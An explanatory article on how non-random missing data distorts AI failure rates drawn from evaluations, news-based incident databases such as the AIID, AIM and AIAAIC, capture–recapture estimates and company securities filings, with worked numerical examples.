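# Non-random missing data in AI incident reports and evaluations

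## How missing records distort a failure rate

Most public knowledge of how often AI systems fail comes from incident reports and evaluations. Journalists, companies, regulators and users write incident reports about events in which an AI system led to harm. In an evaluation, a developer or an outside group runs a model on a set of tasks and counts how many it gets wrong. Both kinds of record have gaps. For example, journalists may not cover a dull malfunction, a user may close the window without complaining, and a test run may crash before anyone scores it.

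Missing data are non-random when the chance that an event is recorded depends on how the event turned out, even after the analyst has accounted for everything else in the records. A failure rate calculated from such records can easily be nine times too high or four times too low, and collecting more records in the same way does not reduce the error.

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians still use the vocabulary that grew out of that paper.

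### Units, failures and records

A unit is whatever the analyst counts, such as a conversation, a mile of driving, a task or an evaluation run. Let Y be 1 if the unit failed and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the unit ended up in the data and 0 otherwise. The failure rate, p, is the average of Y over all units, including unrecorded ones. Its denominator is the number of units, called the exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur.

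The recording probability is the chance that R equals 1 for a unit of a given kind. It is r₁ for failures and r₀ for units that did not fail. The analyst sees Y only where R equals 1, so they cannot determine r₁ or r₀ from the data.

Missing units are easy to confuse with wrong labels. If a human or automated grader marks a dangerous answer in a logged conversation as harmless, the unit is present but its label is wrong. Regrading a sample of the log would reveal this problem, but it would not recover a conversation that the company never stored.

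The third defect is an unknown denominator. A collection of news stories about chatbot failures contains only failures, because nobody writes up the conversations that went well. In the notation above, r₀ is zero, so failures make up 100% of the records whatever the true rate is. To calculate that rate, the analyst has to find the exposure, such as the total number of conversations, in another source. All three defects can occur together. For example, a company might hear only from users who complain, misread some of the complaints, and decline to publish how many conversations it hosts.

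### Three kinds of missingness

Data are *missing completely at random* when every unit has the same probability of being recorded. In *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, the statistician Van Buuren gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. The same applies to a language model's answers lost to a slow connection or a provider's request limit, provided that these losses are equally likely for easy and hard questions. The remaining records are then a random sample of the whole, so their failure rate is correct on average.

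*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts both such losses and safety refusals in this category. The refusals seem misplaced, because a model refuses based on what a question asks. Refusals are therefore concentrated on particular questions, and those may well be questions the model would have answered unusually well or badly.

Data are *missing at random* when the recording probability depends only on things the analyst has observed. The name is misleading because recording can be very uneven across groups, as long as it is even within each group the analyst can identify. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a comparison of 18 large language models, lacks 47,521 scores, or 4.29% of the total, partly because some saved versions of models were unavailable. These scores are missing at random if, for a given model, they would have looked like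 the scores on file. The researchers relied on an assumption like this when they filled gaps with predictions from a system trained only on the observed scores.

When a log stores a larger share of conversations from some products than from others, its overall failure rate can be wrong, but weighting can correct it. In an invented example, a company hosts 500,000 conversations on a business product, where 0.4% fail, and 500,000 on a consumer product, where 1.6% fail, so the true overall rate is 1%. The company stores a random 10% of the business conversations and a random 1% of the consumer ones. Its log then holds 55,000 conversations with about 280 failures, a rate of 0.51%. The log still gives the correct rate for each product, and weighting those rates by each product's share of all conversations gives the true rate of 1%.

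Data are *missing not at random* when the probability that a value is recorded depends on the value itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything observed. For example, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes the people who rate chatbot conversations as a small minority of users, who are sometimes delighted but far more often annoyed because something broke. Whether a conversation gets a rating therefore depends on its quality, which is what the analyst wants to estimate. Sorting conversations by product or language does not remove the problem if annoyed users within each group are still more likely to leave a rating.

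In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentioned "missing completely at random"; Rubin wrote instead of data that were both missing at random and "observed at random". They also found that later authors had used "missing at random" for two different conditions. The weaker one concerns only the gaps that actually occurred. The stronger one covers every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, and an analyst needs it to show that an estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. The stronger condition is the relevant one for failure rates, because anyone estimating a failure rate wants the estimate to behave this way.

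### What selective recording does to the odds

Suppose that r₁ and r₀ differ. How far off is the recorded rate? The answer follows from Bayes' rule, which Van Buuren's *Nonignorable missing data* uses to connect the distribution of all values with the distribution of the recorded ones. Let f be the share of all units that end up in the data. Among the records, failures then make up a share of r₁ × p ÷ f, and units that went fine make up a share of r₀ × (1 − p) ÷ f. Dividing the failures' share by the other share gives the odds of failure, that is, the number of failures for each non-failure, and f cancels:

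recorded odds of failure = true odds of failure × (r₁ ÷ r₀)

Suppose a company's AI has 1,000,000 conversations, and 1% of them are failures. In the first case, the company relies on users who write in, and it hears about 5% of the failures and 0.5% of the other conversations. In the second case, it starts with its complete log and runs a cleaning filter that drops conversations with error messages or abrupt endings, which keeps 20% of the failures and 80% of the other conversations.

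| | All conversations | Users who write in | Log after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Non-failures | 990,000 | 4,950 | 792,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.25% |

The formula gives the same results. The true odds are 1 to 99. Counting only the users who write in multiplies the true odds by ten, giving 10 to 99, or a rate of 9.2%. The filter multiplies the true odds by a quarter, giving 0.25 to 99, or a rate of 0.25%. When failures are rare, odds and rates are nearly equal, so multiplying the true rate by r₁ ÷ r₀ gives a quick approximation of the observed rate.

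The distortion depends only on the ratio of the recording probabilities. A company that recorded 50% of failures and 5% of non-failures would also get a recorded failure rate of 9.2%, with ten times as many records. An analyst who knows the ratio can therefore recover the true rate from the recorded one without knowing r₁ or r₀ separately. An analyst who can only guess at the ratio can run a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the estimate under different assumptions about the missing units. If the recorded rate is 9.2% and the ratio is between 5 and 20, the true rate is between about 2% and 0.5%.

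Comparisons can also remain accurate despite missing records. If two chatbots have the same ratio of recording probabilities, both sets of odds are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the analyst divides one by the other. But the ratios may differ, because one chatbot's users may be more patient than the other's.

The formula can also be used to estimate the ratio in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployed language model whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback and 83% after correction. If both numbers are shares of good conversations, the odds of failure were 17 to 83 after correction but 66 to 34 in the raw feedback, so failed conversations were about nine and a half times as likely as good ones to draw feedback. The 83% comes from a statistical correction, so this ratio is only as reliable as that correction. Still, it makes the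 tenfold ratio in the invented example look realistic.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A natural response to a doubtful estimate is to collect more data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows when this works. For a failure rate, it reads:

recorded rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

In this identity, ρ is the correlation between R and Y across all units, f is the share of units in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ equals √(p × (1 − p)). Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

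The identity follows from the definition of the recorded rate, which is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R. Subtracting the average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. The covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f × (1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the result. No step depends on how the records came about, so the identity holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct. Wrong labels add a separate error, which Meng considers much harder to handle.

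For the users who write in, f is 0.00545, which makes the quantity factor 13.5, and σ is 0.0995. A correlation of about 0.06, which most researchers would ignore, is therefore enough to produce an error of 8.2 percentage points.

For the filtered log, the correlation is −0.15, more than twice as strong, but the error is only −0.75 percentage points because the company kept 79% of its conversations, which reduces the quantity factor to 0.51. An error of that size still matters when failures are rare, since it would make a true failure rate of 1% appear as 0.25%.

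Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would, on average, miss the truth by as much. It is roughly f ÷ (1 − f), divided by the square of ρ. The 794,000 conversations in the filtered log are equivalent to about 177 drawn at random, and the 5,450 from users who write in are equivalent to one or two. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would be more accurate than either, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

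If the service grows a hundredfold, to 100 million conversations, and users keep writing in at the same rates, all three factors stay the same, so the error stays at 8.2 points. But the estimate looks more precise. An analyst who treats the records as a random sample would report a 95% confidence interval of 8.4% to 9.9% before the growth and 9.10% to 9.25% after it. Meng calls this narrowing around the wrong number the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

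Encouraging more users to write in does not reduce the error either if it raises everyone's recording probability by the same factor. Suppose the company doubles both recording probabilities, to 10% and 1%. The quantity factor falls from 13.5 to 9.5, but the correlation rises from 0.061 to 0.086, which cancels the gain. This follows from the odds formula, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still ten. The error shrinks only if the company brings the two probabilities closer together or records nearly every unit.

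Meng applied his analysis to the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and telling a survey so. Even with answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, a correlation that small reduces the effective sample size to about 400. The problem is worse for AI failure rates than for polls of close elections, because an error of a few percentage points is small relative to a vote share near 50% but can make up most of the estimate when a failure rate is near 1%.

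### Counts without a denominator

Many sources on AI failures offer no rate, only a count: so many incidents this year, so many last year. The recording probability enters a count more directly:

expected count = exposure × failure rate × recording probability of a failure

A count of 50 recorded failures could come from a million uses with a failure rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance that each failure is recorded. It could also come from a million uses with a failure rate of 1% and a 0.5% chance of recording, or from 100,000 uses with a failure rate of 1% and a 5% chance of recording. We cannot tell these cases apart from the count alone. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about raw incident counts, which depend on how often each use causes harm, how widely the system is deployed, and how readily people notice and report harm.

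A failure must also cause harm to count as an incident. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) describe a hypothetical lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month, 3% of which involve a technical failure. With almost no human oversight, 85% of the failures cause harm, for an expected 25.5 incidents a month. With human review, 15% do, for 4.5 incidents. The model fails 30 times a month in both cases. Under review, most of those failures become near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and an incident database would omit them even if it recorded every incident. If the database recorded 10% of incidents, it would show between two and three a month without review and about one every two months with it. The lender would be safer with review, but a reader who took the drop as evidence of a better model would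 be wrong.

Missing records distort trends over time somewhat less than they distort levels. If the probability of recording a failure stays constant, it cancels when the analyst divides this year's count by last year's, and part of Mengesha and colleagues' method relies on this. To find the trend in the failure rate, the analyst also needs to know how exposure changed. Their case study covers US users who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations, which is the exposure, rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore increased by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough figures based on company statistics and web traffic, and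 the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate fell.

Analysts too readily assume that the probability of recording a failure is constant. It can change with press interest in AI, the law and users' habits, all of which vary from year to year. If exposure and the failure rate stay the same but journalists become twice as likely to cover a failure, the count doubles. The number of real, distinct incidents on record is still a lower bound on the true number. To go beyond that bound, an analyst needs some estimate of the recording probability, for instance from capture–recapture, which infers it from the overlap between separate lists of incidents.

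### Why recorded data alone cannot show that gaps are random

If recording differs between groups that the analyst can see, the data are not missing completely at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) describes formal tests based on this principle. Although no test can verify that data are missing at random, the paper shows that a test can refute this assumption in some datasets with two or more incomplete variables.

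Two invented datasets show why. Each describes an evaluation of 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. Of these runs, 600 have scores and 400 do not. The recorded runs are identical in both datasets, which differ only in what happened in the missing runs on hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recorded runs | 450 | 150 | 600 |
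| Failures among recorded runs | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Failures among missing runs, dataset A | 1 of 50 | 70 of 350 | 71 of 400 |
| Failures among missing runs, dataset B | 1 of 50 | 210 of 350 | 211 of 400 |
| True failure rate, dataset A | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| True failure rate, dataset B | 2% | 48% | 25% |

An analyst who sees only the recorded runs can tell that the gaps are not completely random, because 90% of the easy runs have scores and only 30% of the hard ones do. The raw failure rate of 6.5% (39 of 600) is therefore suspect. Adjusting for difficulty gives 11%. This is correct in dataset A, where failed and successful runs on hard tasks had the same 30% chance of being scored, so the data are missing at random given difficulty. In dataset B, the true rate is more than twice that, because a failed run on a hard task had a 12.5% chance of being scored and a successful one had a 46% chance,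 perhaps because failed runs tended to hit a time limit. Every number the analyst can compute from the recorded runs is the same in both datasets.

The example is an instance of a theorem that Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model in which data are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the recorded data exactly as well. The second model keeps everything the first implies about the recorded values and replaces only its predictions for the missing ones. In the table, this means giving the missing runs in each difficulty group the failure rate of the recorded runs in that group, which turns dataset B into dataset A. An analyst can still test the two kinds of model against each other within a chosen family of models, but the result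 depends on the choice of family, which the data cannot confirm.

*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) identifies the absence of "self-censoring" as the assumption that cannot be tested. Self-censoring occurs when a variable's own value influences whether it goes missing. This assumption is in doubt for AI failures, where the question is nearly always whether failing made a case more or less likely to be recorded.

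Trying several methods to see whether they agree does not help either. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, note that at most one distribution that is missing at random can match a given set of recorded data, as long as every kind of unit has some chance of a complete record. All methods that assume only missingness at random will therefore converge on that distribution as the data grow, whether or not the assumption is true. On dataset B, they would all converge on 11%.

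Analysts often adjust for more background variables as a precaution, but Mathur and colleagues show that even a fully observed variable can introduce a bias that was not there before. Their analysis of a Swedish health survey indicated that income was such a variable, and including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero. They recommend choosing variables based on what is known about why records go missing. In an evaluation with a time limit, for example, an analyst would consider how the limit affects failing runs before deciding what to adjust for.

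*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states that when data are missing not at random, the recorded data cannot determine the quantity of interest without further assumptions. An analyst can still compute bounds, the lowest and highest rates compatible with the records, but narrowing them requires information or assumptions from outside the records. Meng could calculate his correlation because an election eventually reveals the true vote, and he suggests using such values to judge how wrong the next set of polls might be. AI evaluators can often get outside information more directly, by going back to the missing units. If the evaluators in the example picked 50 of the 350 missing hard runs at random and repeated them without the time limit, they would expect about 10 failures under dataset A and about 30 under dataset B.

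## Incident databases built from news reports

Three public databases collect AI incidents, mainly from news reports. None of them tracks how often people use AI without harm, so they yield counts rather than rates. The counts are also selective, because the databases usually include a harm only if the news has covered it.

### How the databases collect entries

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, modeling it on aviation's practice of archiving failures. Its first entries came largely from Google. According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took keywords from an existing set of links, searched for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. AIID staff advise users to treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents."

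Today anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, which they define as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 4,932 of the submissions came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword alerts and searches. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the AIID's count as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

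The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where harm occurred; hazards, where harm could plausibly follow; and unrelated news. They also classify the individual articles, and the event gets the majority label. The software then compares each new event with similar earlier ones and merges those that match.

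Automated collection produces far more entries than human editors do. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, about 5,000 more than Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year. More than a third of the entries they counted were hazards. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026.

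The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Like the AIID, it accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them, but it also covers controversies, such as a complaint that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 AIAAIC entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. The AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes harms that stay private.

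| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds entries | Volunteers and editors | Software that scans the news | Volunteers and editors |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Public incidents and controversies |
| Entries | 1,460 (mid-2026) | About 19,533 (December 2026) | 905 (May 2024) |

### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. A report that passes all five must still fit the database's definition of an incident.

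Suppose that facial recognition software matches a suspect's photo to an innocent woman, and the police arrest her. Detection is easy because she knows she did not commit the crime. Attribution is harder because, if nobody tells her or her lawyer that the lead came from software, the arrest looks like an ordinary case of mistaken identity. Next, someone has to create a record of the software's role, and the record has to survive. Disclosure requires that the record reach a person willing to publicize it, such as a lawyer who sues or a reporter who follows the case. If prosecutors quietly drop the charges, the software's role may never become public. The last step is capture, when an AIID volunteer reads the resulting article or AIM's software picks it up.

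Some wrongful arrests involving facial recognition do reach the databases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a Tennessee woman who reportedly spent months in jail over a fraud case in North Dakota. But we do not know what share of such arrests the reported cases represent. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union tally of ten wrongful arrests through 2024, all of which reached the courts or the press. Seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches up to April 2023. State and local police conduct most searches, and no one keeps a full inventory of theirs.

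The probabilities of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences at each one become large by the end. A harm with an 87% chance of passing each of the five filters enters the database half the time, while one with a 46% chance at each enters only 2% of the time.

In a hypothetical year with 10,000 AI harms, 1,000 are prominent and each have a 50% chance of entering the database, while the other 9,000 are obscure and each have a 2% chance. The database would hold about 500 prominent harms and 180 obscure ones, missing 93% of the total. Prominent harms would make up 74% of its entries but only 10% of all harms. In missing-data theory, the absent harms are missing not at random unless the analyst can observe whatever made some harms prominent.

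Sudden, dramatic and novel harms are the most likely to enter these databases, especially if AI is clearly to blame and the victim is an English speaker with the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral. They expect algorithmic bias cases that people take to court to be moderately likely to enter, and slow, diffuse harms to be the least likely. An example of a slow, diffuse harm is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to fight it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

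The same pattern distorts comparisons between types of harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases and coded 316 as sexualization and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. These counts don't show that sexualization is four times as common, because fake nude images of a classmate lead to police reports and headlines, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Jiao and colleagues also make this point and treat their ranking as a description of public reporting.

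Companies could supply much of what the press misses, but McGregor argues that the firms that best understand a failure are often the most reluctant to document it, because plaintiffs' lawyers would seek a written record of harms in a lawsuit. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged public acknowledgments by the developers and deployers involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found one for only 5.8% of new incidents.

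Some harms are hard to count even when they are well known. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) ask whether this is one incident or one for each family. They raise a similar problem with popular chatbots, where even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. A database's total would depend on whether it listed such a case as one incident or thousands.

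### Does a rising count mean rising danger?

The AIID's incident count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. A 55% rise in exposure, in the failure rate, or in the probability that an incident is recorded could alone explain this increase.

Exposure has clearly grown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of incidents involving generative and other frontier AI with the use of those systems from 2023 to 2025. AIID incidents involving them roughly doubled, while companies' spending on access to the underlying models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The paper also builds a broader incident index from the AIID, lawsuits and company disclosures, and a usage index from several measures. On these indices, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data source gave a fall of between 69% and 89%.

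These figures are strong evidence against reading the raw totals as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. They are weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the ratio of incidents to usage also depends on the probability that an incident is recorded. If that probability stayed constant, the failure rate per dollar fell by 91%. If it dropped to a quarter of its 2023 level, the failure rate fell by 65%, and if it dropped to about a twelfth, the failure rate did not fall at all.

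Mengesha and colleagues prefer classifying trends to estimating levels because, they argue, a stable bias cancels out when comparing periods. The argument is sound, but it assumes a fixed method of measurement, and we have several reasons to doubt that the probability of an incident being recorded in these databases has stayed constant.

#### Media attention

When AI becomes a bigger story, reporters cover failures they would once have ignored. The OECD tries to allow for this by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. The OECD's website says incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation on AIM, describes the share as stable. Either result suggests that growing coverage of AI accounts for much of the rise in AIM's totals.

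Incidents' share of AI news does not measure how often systems fail. If coverage of AI investment doubled and nothing else changed, that share would fall without any system becoming safer. Media attention also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking share, and others intermittent bursts. A correction based on total AI news would miss these differences.

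#### Harms that stop being news

Trout and colleagues expect underreporting to grow as AI failures become routine, and they suspect that this effect heavily outweighs any increase in reporting from greater public attention. For example, news outlets may not cover the hundredth lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot, even though they covered the first. If Trout and colleagues are right, AIID counts understate the growth in incidents, and part of the apparent improvement per unit of use comes from fading media interest. But they measure neither effect, so the direction of the net bias remains a matter of judgment.

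The recorded trend can be wrong even when the recording probability for each kind of harm is constant, because the bias also depends on the mix of harms. In the imaginary year above, 10,000 harms produced 680 entries. If the next year also has 10,000 harms, but only 500 are prominent and 9,500 are obscure, the database will hold 440 entries. The count falls by 35% although the number of harms has not changed.

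#### Editors' effort

AIID counts depend on the work of a few people. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the database's incidents by May 2024. Atherton, one of its editors, added or oversaw 109 entries between February and April 2026, when he ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe. These entries include fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least eight of the 109 cover incidents from 2024.

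Searches like these make the database more complete but its trends harder to interpret. In the imaginary year, if editors found 6% of obscure harms instead of 2%, the total would rise from 680 to 1,040 with no additional harm. That 53% increase is about as large as the AIID's actual rise from 2024 to 2025.

Late additions make the most recent year's count look low compared with earlier years, because editors have had the least time to search for its incidents. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that counts for past years continue to change. Analysts can compare years more fairly by counting only entries added within a fixed period after the event, such as twelve months. This would correct for the extra time editors have had to search older years, but not for the effect of a new search campaign.

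#### Duplicates and changes of method

AIM adds articles to an event for four days. A lawsuit or an investigation can bring an incident back into the news months later, and the new articles are then likely to become separate entries. For their case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

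Two of the monitor's entries for December 1, 2026, have a similar problem. One combines a UK test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on Canadian government systems. The other covers what appears to be the same Canadian breach. Counting entries gives two incidents, though only one of the events harmed anyone outside a test.

Human editing reduces duplication, but entries can still differ greatly in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harms described in AIID entries on self-harm. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two broad stories, one about an OpenAI statement on its users, accounted for nearly all of the increase.

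The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It is reclassifying earlier events to match, but until it finishes, comparisons across that date will reflect changes in the software as well as in the news.

Trends are most credible when an analyst looks at one narrow type of harm, removes duplicates by hand, and checks that the sources and the search effort stayed the same. Even then, the trend covers only reported harms and does not show how many harms the databases miss.

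### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

For incidents, list A plays the part of the first catch and list B the second. If the lists are independent, the share of list B that also appears on list A should equal the share of all incidents that appears on list A. In symbols, overlap ÷ B = A ÷ N, where N is the unknown total. Rearranging gives:

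N = (A × B) ÷ overlap

Suppose each of two databases independently catches 6.8% of 10,000 harms, whatever their type. Each will hold 680 entries, and about 46 will appear in both. The formula estimates the total number of harms as 680 × 680 ÷ 46, or roughly 10,000, even though the databases together hold only about 1,300 different harms.

The method depends on four conditions. The lists must cover the same kind of event over the same period. The analyst must recognize when two entries describe the same incident. An incident's presence on one list must not change its chance of being on the other. And incidents must not differ in ways that make some more likely to appear on both lists.

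News databases violate the last condition badly. Return to the 1,000 prominent harms, which each list catches half the time, and the 9,000 obscure ones, which each catches 2% of the time:

| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| On list A | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| On list B | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| On both lists | 250 | 3.6 | 253.6 |
| Estimate from the formula | 1,000 | 9,000 | about 1,800 |

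The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 254 entries instead of 46, because both are full of the same prominent harms. The resulting estimate of 1,800 is less than a fifth of the true total, yet an analyst would take the large overlap as a sign that the databases had found most of the harms.

Applying the formula separately to prominent and obscure harms gives the right answer, as the table shows. But this requires knowing how prominent each harm was, and analysts mostly learn that from the coverage it received. They could group incidents by country, language or type of harm instead, but differences within each group would still bias the result. The estimate for obscure harms is also imprecise because it depends on only three or four shared entries. It would be 16,200 with two shared entries and 5,400 with six.

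The estimate is also limited when both databases rely on the same news coverage. Suppose the press covers 1,500 of the 10,000 harms, and each database independently picks up 40% of those. Each database then holds 600 entries, 240 of which appear in both, and the formula gives 1,500. This is the correct number of harms that made the news, but the overlap between the databases can't show how many harms the press missed.

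Real databases also copy from each other. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the AIAAIC was among the largest contributors to the AIID, with 25 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Copying inflates the overlap between lists, which lowers the estimate of total harms. In the example where each list catches 6.8% of all harms, copying 46 entries from one list to the other would cut the estimate from 10,000 to about 5,400.

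Missed matches, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. An analyst may not notice that two entries describe the same event if their headlines differ, and missing half of the 254 shared entries would double the estimate to about 3,600. Duplicates within AIM would also raise the estimate by inflating that list's length. If the analyst has cleaned and matched the lists well, the remaining bias is usually downward, so the result is a rough lower bound on the number of harms.

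#### What could repair the estimate

With three or more lists, analysts can use log-linear models, which allow some lists to overlap more than chance would predict. Three lists divide the known incidents into seven groups, one for each combination of lists an incident can appear on. In the model, the logarithm of each group's expected size is a sum of terms, one for each list and one for each pair of lists that tend to include the same incidents. Analysts then extrapolate from the model to estimate the size of the eighth group, the incidents on no list.

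Seven groups are just enough to fit all the terms for single lists and pairs. The analyst has to assume that no additional dependence involves all three lists together. Under that assumption, the number of missing incidents is:

missing = (on all three × only A × only B × only C) ÷ (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Adding a third news database to the example, with the same 50% and 2% chances, raises the estimated total from 1,800 to roughly 3,000 harms. On average, 125 harms appear on all three lists, about 129 on each pair of lists but not the third, and 298 on each list alone. From these counts, the formula estimates about 1,560 missing harms. The total is still far below 10,000 because all three databases are more likely to include the same prominent harms, which violates the model's assumption. The analyst could not detect this error from the lists, since a model with seven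 terms fits the seven counts perfectly even when its assumption is false.

A second list of a different kind can improve the estimate more than several further lists of the same kind. Suppose a register catches 5% of all harms regardless of prominence. It would contain 50 prominent and 450 obscure harms, of which 25 and 9 would also be in the news database. The formula then gives 680 × 500 ÷ 34, or exactly 10,000. The news database is still biased, but the register acts as a random sample of harms, so the analyst can estimate the database's coverage from the 6.8% of the register that also appears in it.

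Insurance claims, consumer complaints, court records and companies' securities filings could each serve as such a register. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from policyholders. None of these sources is a random sample either. If the register included 5% of obscure harms but only 1% of prominent ones, perhaps because companies settled the prominent cases before anyone filed a claim, the estimate would rise to about 22,000. A source with different biases is useful only if the analyst knows something about those biases.

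Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on capture–recapture in epidemiology but do not use the method to make an estimate for AI incidents. The formula requires the number of incidents that appear in more than one database. Anyone who merges the databases already has to do much of the work of finding that number, because they have to identify duplicates. Jiao and colleagues, for example, excluded duplicates when they combined the three databases.

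For some harms, a survey can supply the recording probability without any matching. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AIID for deepfake investment scams that year returned 21 entries, some of which covered many victims. Complaints are incomplete too. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organization. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would imply roughly 92,000 victims. This estimate is crude because the surveys are old and many victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. But the surveys included victims who had not complained, and news databases cannot provide such a sample. For harms that are very common or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend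 prevalence surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

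## What companies disclose about their own incidents

Companies that build and run AI systems learn of failures that no journalist hears about. Others learn of them only if the law requires disclosure or the companies choose to publish. US securities filings are one of the few places to check for them. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks (those a reasonable investor would consider important) and can face liability for misleading statements.

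### Warnings in securities filings

For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC and AIM, after merging duplicates and removing AIM's hazards. They then gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of those, the company had filed both before and after the incident.

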